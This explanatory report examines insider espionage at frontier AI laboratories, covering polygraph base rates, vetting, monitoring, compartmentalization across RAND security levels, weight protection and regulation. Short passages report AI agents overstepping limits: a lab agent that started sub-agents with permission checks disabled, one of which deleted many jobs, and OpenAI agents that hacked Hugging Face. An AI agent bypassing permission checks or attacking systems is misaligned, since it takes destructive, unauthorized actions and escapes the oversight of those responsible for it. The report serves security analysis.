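The result gets worse as spies get rarer. If the laboratory has two spies, which fits the Manhattan Project's record better than five, the sensitive test flags about 100 innocent people for each spy. With five spies, even an imaginary test that caught 95 percent of spies and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of innocent people would flag two innocent people for each spy.

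Someone who fails the test at the sensitive setting has a 2.5 percent chance of being a spy, five times the average. The National Research Council therefore recommends that agencies, if they use the test at all, treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors often follow a rough screening test with a more accurate one, but nobody has an accurate second test for spying.

Real polygraphs are probably worse than the one in the example. The National Research Council found a median accuracy index of 0.86 in laboratory data, mostly from experiments in which volunteers lied about a mock crime. Screening is harder because the examiner has no particular crime to ask about and has to ask general questions, such as whether the person has ever revealed a secret. A foreign intelligence service can also teach its agents to control their responses. The Energy Department later cut its polygraph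 program from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

Polygraphs may still deter some people and frighten others into confessing. But the National Research Council found no evidence that a working polygraph produces more confessions than one that doesn't work but that the subject believes does. It was more concerned that officials would trust the results and relax other precautions. Private laboratories mostly can't use the test, because the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most American companies from screening applicants or staff with it.

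### Spies who passed

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold Moscow the names of Soviet officials secretly working for the CIA, passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991 while he was spying. His handlers had told him to sleep well, stay calm and be friendly to the examiner. Ana Montes, Cuba's source at the Pentagon, passed one in 1994, about nine years after she started spying. Robert Hanssen never took one in his 25 years at the FBI.

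Information from other people did more to expose them. A colleague reported doubts about Montes in 1996, but she talked her way through the interview that followed and kept her job until 2001. The FBI identified Hanssen after paying a former Russian intelligence officer $7 million for a file. Google learned of Linwei Ding's plans from an outside tip. A laboratory can't buy Russian intelligence files as the FBI did, but it can make it easy for staff to report something odd.

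### Before the first day

Commercial background checks usually cover criminal records and past employers. They can catch an applicant who invents a degree or hides a conviction, but they don't help against a stolen identity, as KnowBe4 discovered with its North Korean recruit. An agent whom a state has prepared for years will have a real degree and no convictions. Most other recruitment routes begin after the check, when an employee runs into debt, falls in love or receives a threat against her parents.

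Government clearances require much more thorough checks. Gekker and colleagues describe investigations into a person's finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, with possible legal penalties for lying. These questions are directly relevant to bribery and coercion, which commercial checks ignore. The agenda suggests either extending national clearances to researchers in sensitive posts or using parts of the process, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence, without granting formal clearance. Experts ranked the idea tenth for cost-effectiveness.

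It is hard to tell how well clearances work. Investigators had approved 138 of the spies in Herbig's study at least once, but nobody knows how many would-be spies the process turned away or discouraged from applying. The low rate of known spying among clearance holders isn't due only to vetting, since most of them know little worth selling. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the use of cleared staff a more direct defense against planted agents than the measures at lower levels, "though still imperfect".

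### After hiring

Security clearances used to be reviewed only every five or ten years. The US government now runs continuous evaluation, which automatically checks clearance holders against records of arrests, debts and foreign travel. It can find an arrest years before the next review would have, and may reveal that an employee has become easier to bribe. It is unlikely to detect someone who volunteers to spy for ideological reasons and has no money problems, or to reveal that someone has threatened an employee's brother abroad by phone.

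Such records can miss what coworkers notice. The people around Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman with a Top Secret clearance, had better evidence about him than any database. He wasn't working for a foreign state, but he posted classified documents in an online chat group for months before his arrest in April 2023. Colleagues had seen him taking notes on classified material, and his superiors had warned him, but the Air Force's inspector general found that some of them deliberately failed to report everything they knew.

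Companies have a closer view of what employees do at work. User and entity behavior analytics software learns each account's normal activity, such as which folders an engineer opens and when, and raises an alert when the pattern changes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include this software from SL3 upward. At SL4 they would combine building-entry logs, travel, unusual meetings and the content of communications. They also recommend compulsory vacations, because a colleague who covers someone's duties for two weeks may notice what that person has been hiding.

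Monitoring has had some success against people who copy files. It flagged one of the engineers charged in the Ghandali case, and xAI's logs led to its lawsuit against Xuechen Li. But it missed Ding's uploads for a year. Published research on these tools reveals little about how well they detect real spies, because much of it uses invented data, which contains only the kinds of misconduct its designers imagined. One widely used dataset from Carnegie Mellon University simulates 4,000 employees, five of whom are malicious.

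Because spies are rare, daily monitoring also produces mostly false alerts. Suppose the software watches 1,000 employees and wrongly flags each innocent person on one working day in 1,000, or about 250 times a year in total. If each of the five spies also triggers one alert, 98 percent of the alerts concern innocent people, and a tired analyst may dismiss the five real ones just as quickly. A spy who has copied files since the first week may trigger no alert, because the software counts the copying as that person's normal behavior. The software will also not flag a researcher who reads only what her job requires and passes it on in conversation outside work.

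### Traps, sweeps and goodbyes

Planted documents can help a company identify a leaker whom monitoring has missed. In a canary trap, each person or team receives a slightly different version of a secret, so the leaked version shows where it came from. Elon Musk has said that Tesla once identified a leaker by sending emails that differed only in the number of spaces between sentences. Paraphrasing removes the extra spaces, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest altering the substance instead, such as a setting in a training recipe.

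The trap works only if the company sees the leaked version. Newspapers print what they receive, but an intelligence service can pass a stolen recipe to a closed laboratory and leave no public trace. The method is therefore better suited to catching people who talk to reporters than people who talk to spies, and there is no public record of it catching a state's source at an AI company. A false setting may also mislead the company's own researchers, who could waste an expensive experiment on it.

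Security staff can also search for hidden microphones and cameras. Radio sensors detect devices that transmit, but a recorder can save sound to a memory card without transmitting, so rooms need physical searches too. According to prosecutors, Abdulrahman Alfozan had been recording meetings at OpenAI for weeks before staff found a device. A sweep can find a device planted by anyone, including a cleaner or a visitor, but it can't stop an employee who was invited to the meeting from passing on what they remember.

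When an employee leaves, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend closing her accounts at once, collecting her devices, having her confirm that she has returned or deleted company data, and reminding her of her confidentiality agreement. This is worth taking seriously mainly because researchers at Carnegie Mellon's CERT program found that more than half of the insiders who stole intellectual property took some of it within a month of leaving. Apple discovered Xiaolang Zhang's copying by reviewing his activity when he resigned. An exit interview is weaker evidence, because a thief can lie in it, as Ding did when he signed a statement that he had deleted his files, and it also misses any spy who plans to stay.

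Nearly all of these methods detect either a troubled personal history or the transfer of files. Elicitation involves neither, and coercion may not either. RAND's recommendations rest on expert judgment, and no public study has measured how many state-backed insiders any of these methods finds.

### Should nationality count?

The argument for paying special attention to foreign staff starts with the pressure a government can put on their relatives at home. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, contends that this pressure and China's intelligence law leave Chinese researchers little choice, and warns of a "tremendous insider threat posed by unvetted foreign nationals". RAND's strictest security level, SL5, goes furthest. Only people inside a single national clearance system could see the most sensitive insights,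 and foreign nationals would have no routine access. American clearances normally require citizenship, so a laboratory that adopted them would exclude most of its foreign staff from this work, whatever their individual circumstances.

Part of Mahmood's evidence has weakened. The brief says Ding collaborated with Chinese intelligence officers, but the judge later saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government. The pressure on relatives is better documented, although no public case shows a state using it on an AI researcher.

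American laboratories would struggle without foreign researchers. Mahmood cites an estimate that about 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China. The estimate comes from the think tank MacroPolo's study of authors at a leading conference in 2022, which found that 37 percent had taken theirs in the United States. A first degree doesn't establish nationality, and some of these people have since become American citizens. All 11 researchers Meta announced for its new superintelligence laboratory in June 2025 were immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to the *New York Times*. The companies don't publish such figures for employees with privileged access.

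Nationality can be judged like any other screening test. Suppose 380 of the laboratory's 1,000 employees studied in China, and that four of the five spies are among them, an assumption that favors the test. Removing all 380 would catch the four spies but also exclude 376 innocent people. The sensitive polygraph catches as many spies and flags fewer than half as many innocent people. A foreign service could also respond by recruiting Americans, as Moscow did during the war. Of the seven known spies inside the Manhattan Project's American sites, only Klaus Fuchs was born abroad.

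American law limits such a policy too. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and immigration law protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from discrimination over their citizenship status. Exceptions apply where the government requires a clearance, but a company can't exempt itself by declaring its work sensitive. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that it had made improper demands of some non-citizen recruits during export-control checks.

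The Justice Department concentrated on one country in its China Initiative, which it started in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and ended in February 2022. *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases in late 2021 and found that only 19 involved charges under the Economic Espionage Act, while many of the rest concerned matters such as undisclosed Chinese funding. Of the 148 people charged, 88 percent were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of those charged had been convicted by then, though some of the others were in China, beyond the reach of American courts. The FBI arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2021 over grant paperwork, and prosecutors dropped the case a year later.

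*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Scientists with stronger feelings may have been more likely to answer. A Stanford research center later estimated that departures of Chinese-born scientists rose by 75 percent after the China Initiative began, with two-thirds of those who left going to China. The pandemic and better funding in China could explain some of the rise. AI researchers seem to have been less likely to leave. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025.

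Suspicion can also distort polygraph results. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people may react to the test much as liars do if they belong to a stigmatized group or if others believe they are guilty.

Neither side's evidence supports using citizenship to measure risk. Family ties matter more, because they determine whether a state has someone to threaten. RAND recommends that employees disclose close relationships at SL4. This could help a company protect an employee with vulnerable relatives, but only if she expects help, because an employee who expects to lose her access has a good reason not to disclose them.

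### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three people for mishandling "sensitive information", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all worked on AI safety. The public accounts contain no accusation that any of them worked for a foreign state.

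The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* story in the Hindustan Times. On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Safety researchers read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, so they cared a great deal about the change. A model's design is also one of a company's most valuable secrets, and OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak.

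OpenAI's security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their chats with him on the messaging app Signal to disappear. A week later the company dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters.

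OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the three had broken clear policies and that the investigation had found more than their published letter described. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

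Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute this account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies. They deny being the source of the leak and say it damaged their own work. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which was investigating how OpenAI's AI agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face, and he says the rules for such work were still being written. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from it first. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the company to remove that access. She says that when she opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself.

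KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying he was told he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". All three told the *Journal* that they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether it punished a real breach or misread ordinary work.

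The case would be difficult for any investigator. A security team would expect a spy to have private chats with an outsider, messages that delete themselves and access to an executive's mail. But these are also normal for somebody who works with outside auditors, recruits staff and uses the same app as much of Silicon Valley. A company looking for leaks could hardly ignore disappearing messages, but they also destroy the evidence that could have cleared the researchers.

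### When the leak is a warning

Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. In a post quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, Wang warned remaining staff that they "could be next, without being told why". Twenty House Democrats then asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

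A whistleblower, like a spy, may collect documents that they don't need for their daily work, contact outsiders in private and hide this from their managers. Software that detects this behavior in spies will also flag whistleblowers, and employees whose messages are read by the company can't use a work laptop to ask a lawyer or a member of Congress for confidential advice. Monitoring therefore conflicts with protecting whistleblowers. RAND's framework includes both, with protected channels at SL2 for reporting security problems and surveillance of communications at SL4.

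A leak investigation can remove someone who was worried about spies. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*, says he had warned the board that the company was poorly protected against foreign theft, and that the alleged leak was a safety document he had sent to outside researchers for comment.

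Existing law does little to protect such people. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, but many of the dangers AI researchers want to report aren't illegal. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

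The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report certain dangers. These include security weaknesses that could let foreigners steal AI technology, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill was still pending in November 2026. Mahmood, who wants much tougher action against Chinese espionage, also asks Congress to protect employees who report vulnerabilities through approved channels. People worried about spies have good reason to support such protections, because a leak hunt can frighten employees out of reporting a colleague's strange behavior or an unlocked server.

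Clear rules would remove some of the conflict. Anthropic has told its staff they should share information with METR's embedded evaluators, except in categories such as model architecture, so employees can know in advance which conversations are allowed. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including the safety group Apollo Research. thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

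## How can a laboratory limit what one insider can take?

A laboratory that can't reliably find a spy can assume it already employs one and organize its work so that the spy can't take much. The main method is compartmentalization, the need-to-know rule that the Manhattan Project applied to most of its workers. In their July 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalization the central principle for protecting algorithmic insights.

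At the forecast's starting rate of 0.5 percent, a group of 200 people has a 63 percent chance of containing a spy. That spy can take all of the laboratory's secrets if everyone can read everything. If the laboratory instead divides its secrets equally among five compartments of 40 people, the chance that it employs a spy is still 63 percent, but each compartment has only an 18 percent chance of containing one (1 − 0.995^40). The share of secrets the laboratory can expect to lose therefore falls from 63 to 18 percent. It would lose everything only if every compartment contained a spy, and the chance of that is about one in 5,000.

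In practice, somebody has to combine the teams' results. If five of the 200 people can read all five compartments, there is a 2.5 percent chance that one of them is a spy, which raises the chance of losing everything to at least that much. An intelligence service would also concentrate on those five, because each is worth as much as five sources, one in each compartment. Klaus Fuchs had a job with this kind of access at Los Alamos.

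### One researcher at five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues grade the protection of insights and weights separately, so a company could reach SL4 for its weights but only SL2 for its insights. The levels are cumulative. They illustrate the levels with a single request from a data researcher who needs to know how another team's training recipe responds to different kinds of text. The example below is adapted from theirs.

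Suppose a laboratory has five research teams, each with 40 people and ten valuable secrets. Ruth works on the data team, which chooses and cleans the text for training. She secretly reports to a foreign state. The training team has found a recipe that needs much less computing power, and Ruth's team has a legitimate reason to ask which texts work best with it.

At SL1, the company has secure logins and encrypted chat but no compartments, so Ruth can take all 50 secrets. She opens the training team's folder, reads the whole recipe and then looks through the other teams' folders.

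At SL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it, a rule that depends mostly on managers' judgment. Ruth's request goes through her manager to the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how the recipe responds to different texts. Her working day hardly changes. She can take her own team's ten secrets and anything that friends on other teams tell her over lunch.

At SL3 the compartments become formal. Each has a codeword that doesn't hint at its contents, a list of authorized people and its own confidentiality agreement, and the login system keeps everyone else out. Ruth can't use her own laptop for research, plug in a USB drive or leave notes on her desk. A member of the training team writes a summary without the recipe's details and sends it to Ruth through a logged channel. Because the two compartments have never exchanged anything, the transfer triggers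 an alert. The company runs an insider-threat program, with spot checks and software that looks for unusual behavior. Ruth can still take her team's ten secrets and the summary, but if she starts asking every team for material, the requests may expose her.

At SL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so someone who controls all of the data team's servers still can't read the training team's files. If Ruth, who works on another team, needs a summary of those files, two people from the training team have to approve it. She also needs a second person to open her own team's most sensitive material. Her copy of the summary carries a hidden mark that identifies her, and her computer tracks every document she makes from it and stops her from saving them anywhere unapproved. She leaves her phone outside the secure area, and guards may search her bag when she leaves. She needs permission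 to travel abroad and can work remotely only from a few approved offices. These controls can't stop her from describing what she remembers, though she probably couldn't memorize thousands of lines of code.

At SL5 Ruth doesn't know who works on the training recipe. Her request goes through an office whose staff may know that she asked but may not see the technical content. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand over a storage device at a fixed place. Ruth has a government clearance or an equivalent, belongs to only one compartment, and can't do research from home. The company restricts her travel and may require her to live on site, which gives her fewer chances to meet a handler. But she still knows her team's ten secrets and could pass on the short ones in one conversation.

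In this example, the number of secrets Ruth can take falls from 50 to about ten by SL3 and then stays there. SL4 and SL5 make it harder to remove files, to break in from another compartment and to meet a handler, but they do little to limit what Ruth needs to know for her job. To limit that knowledge, the company would have to split the data team itself, and its members would then struggle to help each other.

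An internal AI assistant can undo these divisions if it has permission to read every team's files. Ruth could ask it how the training recipe works without opening the folder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at frontier companies are increasingly worried about this. Their measures include limits on using secret documents to train models, starting at SL2, and a ban on outside coding assistants for sensitive work at SL4.

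### Protecting the weights

Weights are easier to protect from a single insider because hardly anyone needs to see them directly. In plans that Anthropic (2026) first published in October 2024, researchers would use tools that gave them no direct access to the weights. An employee who did need access would have to give a reason, confirm the request on a hardware device and get a colleague's approval for temporary access. Under this two-person authorization, a spy who wants to copy the weights has to recruit or deceive a colleague. Deception is the more likely problem, since a colleague who approves many requests may not read each one carefully, and the spy's stated reason may be true.

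Cryptography can enforce the two-person rule without relying on an administrator. Suppose the secret key to the weights is the number 7. The company draws the line y = 3x + 7, which crosses the vertical axis at 7, and gives each of three employees one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. One employee alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include such schemes starting at SL3.

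Limits on outgoing data slow a thief who gets past the approvals, but a company that sells access to its model has to let the answers out. Suppose a data center sends customers 1 terabyte of answers a day, and an insider replaces 1 percent of that with encrypted pieces of the weights. The insider could take a 2-terabyte model in 200 days without increasing the total traffic. A possible defense is to check that the model produced each answer. The October 2026 update to Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of the company's safety goals, reports that Anthropic has built a prototype that does this on live traffic.

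Confidential computing protects the weights from people who run the machines. The company stores the weights encrypted. Before a chip can use them, it has to send a signed statement of exactly which software it is running, and a separate service releases the key only if that software is on an approved list. The chip then decrypts the weights inside protected memory, so a technician who copies the disk gets only scrambled data. An insider could try to get a malicious program onto the approved list, so changes to the list also need a second person's approval.

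RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centers designed to keep the most capable states from obtaining models. Data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, would connect each center's strictly separated parts. RAND considers such centers feasible with existing technology and recommends them for uses such as national security and emergency response.

These measures protect insights much less than they protect weights, because researchers have to read and discuss insights. Requiring two people to open a document doesn't stop either of them from remembering it. A limit on outgoing data that would stop the weights still lets a kilobyte of text through. A chip can work on encrypted weights in protected memory, but researchers need to read their team's plans unencrypted.

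### What secrecy costs

At SL1, Ruth gets her answer as soon as she opens a folder. If the SL5 procedure takes three working days and each answer raises another question, an exchange with four questions takes 12 working days. Smaller compartments add to these delays because more pairs of compartments may need to exchange information. Five compartments form 10 pairs, while 20 form 190. Teams may also repeat each other's failed experiments because they aren't allowed to share what didn't work.

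Nobody has published a measurement of how much strict secrecy slows AI research. If it slowed a laboratory by 20 percent, the laboratory would make 9.6 months of progress in a year instead of 12. If a rival's pace stayed the same, the laboratory would lose 2.4 months of its lead each year, about a third of the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones. Secrecy would then have to prevent leaks worth at least 2.4 months a year to break even, and it can't prevent rivals from making their own discoveries. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that Chinese AI scientists and engineers are genuinely innovative, and that it would be a mistake to make policy as if China's advances came only from theft.

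This calculation covers only competition between companies. A laboratory might accept the loss if an insight made it easier to build a weapon, and a government might value a secret more than the company does.

Searches, travel permits and a requirement to live on company premises may also drive away researchers who can work almost anywhere. Those who resign and join a rival take what they remember with them, so strict rules can also cause leaks.

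Secrecy also reduces internal and outside scrutiny. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, used to guarantee that all staff with a regular clearance could read its complete risk reports. Since July 2026, it has guaranteed complete reports to at least 200 employees, while other regular-clearance staff get a version with a few redactions. Anthropic said that some information needed tighter compartmentalization as the company grew. The policy also confirms that Anthropic may give different sections to different outside reviewers, as long as each section gets at least one reviewer. If no reviewer sees the whole report, a problem that is visible only by comparing two sections would be easier to miss.

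The experts in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study agreed that protecting insights requires sophisticated compartmentalization, and they largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about expensive physical protection, such as soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals. Several people from ordinary cybersecurity doubted it was worth the money, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered it essential for defending against states.

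Measures that slow research or change a company's culture were also highly controversial. Supporters and critics disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were worth the disruption, but they generally didn't deny that the measures had drawbacks or that security was needed. Hardly any of the participants were AI researchers, so the study is better evidence of what security professionals think of these drawbacks than of how researchers would react.

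The strictest security levels also take years to prepare. A company can change a folder's permissions in an afternoon, but SL5 requires special buildings, cleared staff and separate suppliers for different compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that companies start on the slowest measures before they know whether they will need them.

### What the laboratories do now

Anthropic publishes the most detail about its current protections, which it calls ASL-3 and introduced in May 2025. Its report at the time lists limits on outgoing data, two-party authorization and controls on the software employees can run. Anthropic describes the security measures as protection against non-state attackers.

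Anthropic's standard excludes the insiders who matter most for espionage. Until May 2025 it excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That month Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. A footnote limited the "basic insider risk" that the standard still covered to people without access to the systems that process weights. An engineer with that access who decided to steal the model would therefore fall outside the standard, even if nobody had recruited her.

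Anthropic's explanation is that ASL-3 is meant to prevent particular catastrophes. The company worried about many people using an unrestricted model to make weapons, and thought they were more likely to get one by defeating the model's safeguards than by theft. It judged that the few employees who could steal a model added little to that risk. For dangers from automated AI research, it mainly worried about sabotage by the AI systems. This reasoning may be sound for those dangers, but it leaves out what a rival state would gain from a stolen model or training method.

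The company's August 2026 risk report lists ten controls on model weights, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). They include approval by two people, hardware security keys and hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic withholds the caveats on six of the ten from the public version and does not identify which six. It again excludes sophisticated insiders, and says that no frontier developer can yet stop them.

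One incident in that report shows how an insider could avoid monitoring. An employee whose AI use Anthropic didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed only because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents from skipping the permission checks, though its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. A spy who used agents the same way to read files without deleting anything might not have been noticed.

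Anthropic plans to close some of these gaps. By January 1, 2027, it wants to have central records of all its critical development work and to use AI to search them for signs of misconduct by employees and AI systems. It has also built a prototype of a research environment cut off from outside networks, mainly to test how much isolation would reduce productivity, but it has not published those results. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon.

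Anthropic removes details of its defenses from the public version of its roadmap so that attackers can't use them, but it shares the full version with all full-time employees. This allows the whole staff to hold the company to its promises, but it also means that any one of them could describe those defenses to a foreign state.

OpenAI has published less about insiders. In a June 2024 description of its research systems, it said that several people had to approve access to sensitive weights and that its network blocked outgoing connections to destinations the company had not approved. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had also restricted who could learn about new algorithms, a practice the company called "information tenting". Employees working on the model later released as o1, code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was in the "Strawberry tent" before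 discussing it in shared areas. The newspaper also described fingerprint checks and computers kept off the internet. These practices resemble parts of SL3 and SL4, but having a few of a level's measures isn't enough to reach it.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels in its Frontier Safety Framework. The September 2025 version recommends security roughly equal to SL2 for models that could give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. RAND designed SL2 to stop outside opportunists, so a model could reach the first threshold without the framework calling for strong protection against insiders. The framework also doesn't certify which level Google has reached.

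Outside estimates of laboratories' security are rough. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, put its fictional leading company at security level 2 (SL2) in early 2026, still working toward SL3. In an April 2026 breach at Anthropic, unauthorized people used a restricted model through a contractor's access. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after that breach, rates frontier companies as broadly equivalent to SL3. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders who act alone, so that rating is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's admission that it can't stop sophisticated insiders. A single rating can also hide the difference between well-protected weights and widely shared research.

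### What the rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most specific rules on insiders. Developers can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security chapter covers the most capable models, and the Act generally presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of them. Signatories must state which attackers they aim to stop, and must include insiders. They commit to background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to unreleased weights, and to training staff to recognize and report insider threats. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta has refused.

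California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer by "internal or external parties", which includes employees. The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection. It covers only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations, so a model can be among the world's best and still fall outside this rule.

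Both sets of rules focus on model weights, and neither has a comparable requirement to protect a training method that an employee can describe in a minute.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could require limits on what each employee can access, but "internal controls" might mean little more than procedures for testing models and reporting problems.

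### Help from governments and competitors

A company can't reach SL5 alone, because it can't issue security clearances or approve a building for classified work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect companies at SL4 and SL5 to need partnerships with national security agencies. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government proposed that defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies help AI developers protect themselves, and it named insider threats among the dangers. In 2026 IFP, a think tank, proposed the more practical step of writing security guidelines for protecting weights and testing them in a government facility. Such a test could also measure how much the guidelines slow people down.

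Much of the recent debate about Chinese theft has been about distillation, which doesn't require an insider. Toner argued in April 2026 that preventing distillation should be only one part of protecting American AI companies, which are also vulnerable to insiders and to the loss of algorithmic secrets.

Companies could also warn each other. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The Action Plan proposed a center where AI companies and the government could exchange warnings. The most useful warnings about insider threats would describe methods, such as posing as a recruiter to approach researchers at several laboratories. A company that saw only one odd message might not recognize it as part of a campaign.

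Sharing the names of suspected spies is much riskier. If a laboratory quietly dismisses a suspect, the next employer gets no warning, but a shared blacklist could end an innocent researcher's career because the field has only a handful of leading employers. Companies would need clear standards of evidence and a way for accused researchers to respond, and they could still be sued for defamation.

### Could automation shrink the group?

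Dean expects automation to help the leading American company cut the number of people with privileged access from about 2,000 to 200 during 2027. The automation this requires is possible. Anthropic considers it plausible that its AI systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

A company that can automate nine-tenths of its research could keep all its researchers and try to do far more research, and competition will push it that way. Anthropic has grown quickly while its agents have taken over more of the work. A tenfold cut in 2027 therefore seems unlikely unless a government demands it or a serious theft frightens the company into it. If it did happen, AI agents would hold much of the access that the researchers had lost.

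Compartments can provide some of the same protection without dismissing anyone. At the same 0.5 percent rate, a company where 200 people can all read everything has a 63 percent chance of losing all its secrets. If it instead keeps 2,000 people and divides them into ten compartments of 200, each compartment has that same 63 percent chance of being lost, so the expected loss is also 63 percent. However, the larger company will almost certainly lose something and very rarely lose everything, while the smaller one loses everything or nothing. If the company cuts its staff to 200 and also divides them into ten compartments of 20, the expected loss falls to 9.5 percent.

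Restricting access to a small group leaves few people to notice when something goes wrong. Dean expects fewer than 100 people to have privileged access after 2027, but Anthropic has promised to show its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, so that some of them can object if the public version is misleading. If those reports contained the company's most valuable secrets, Anthropic would have to break that promise or share the secrets with more people than Dean expects.
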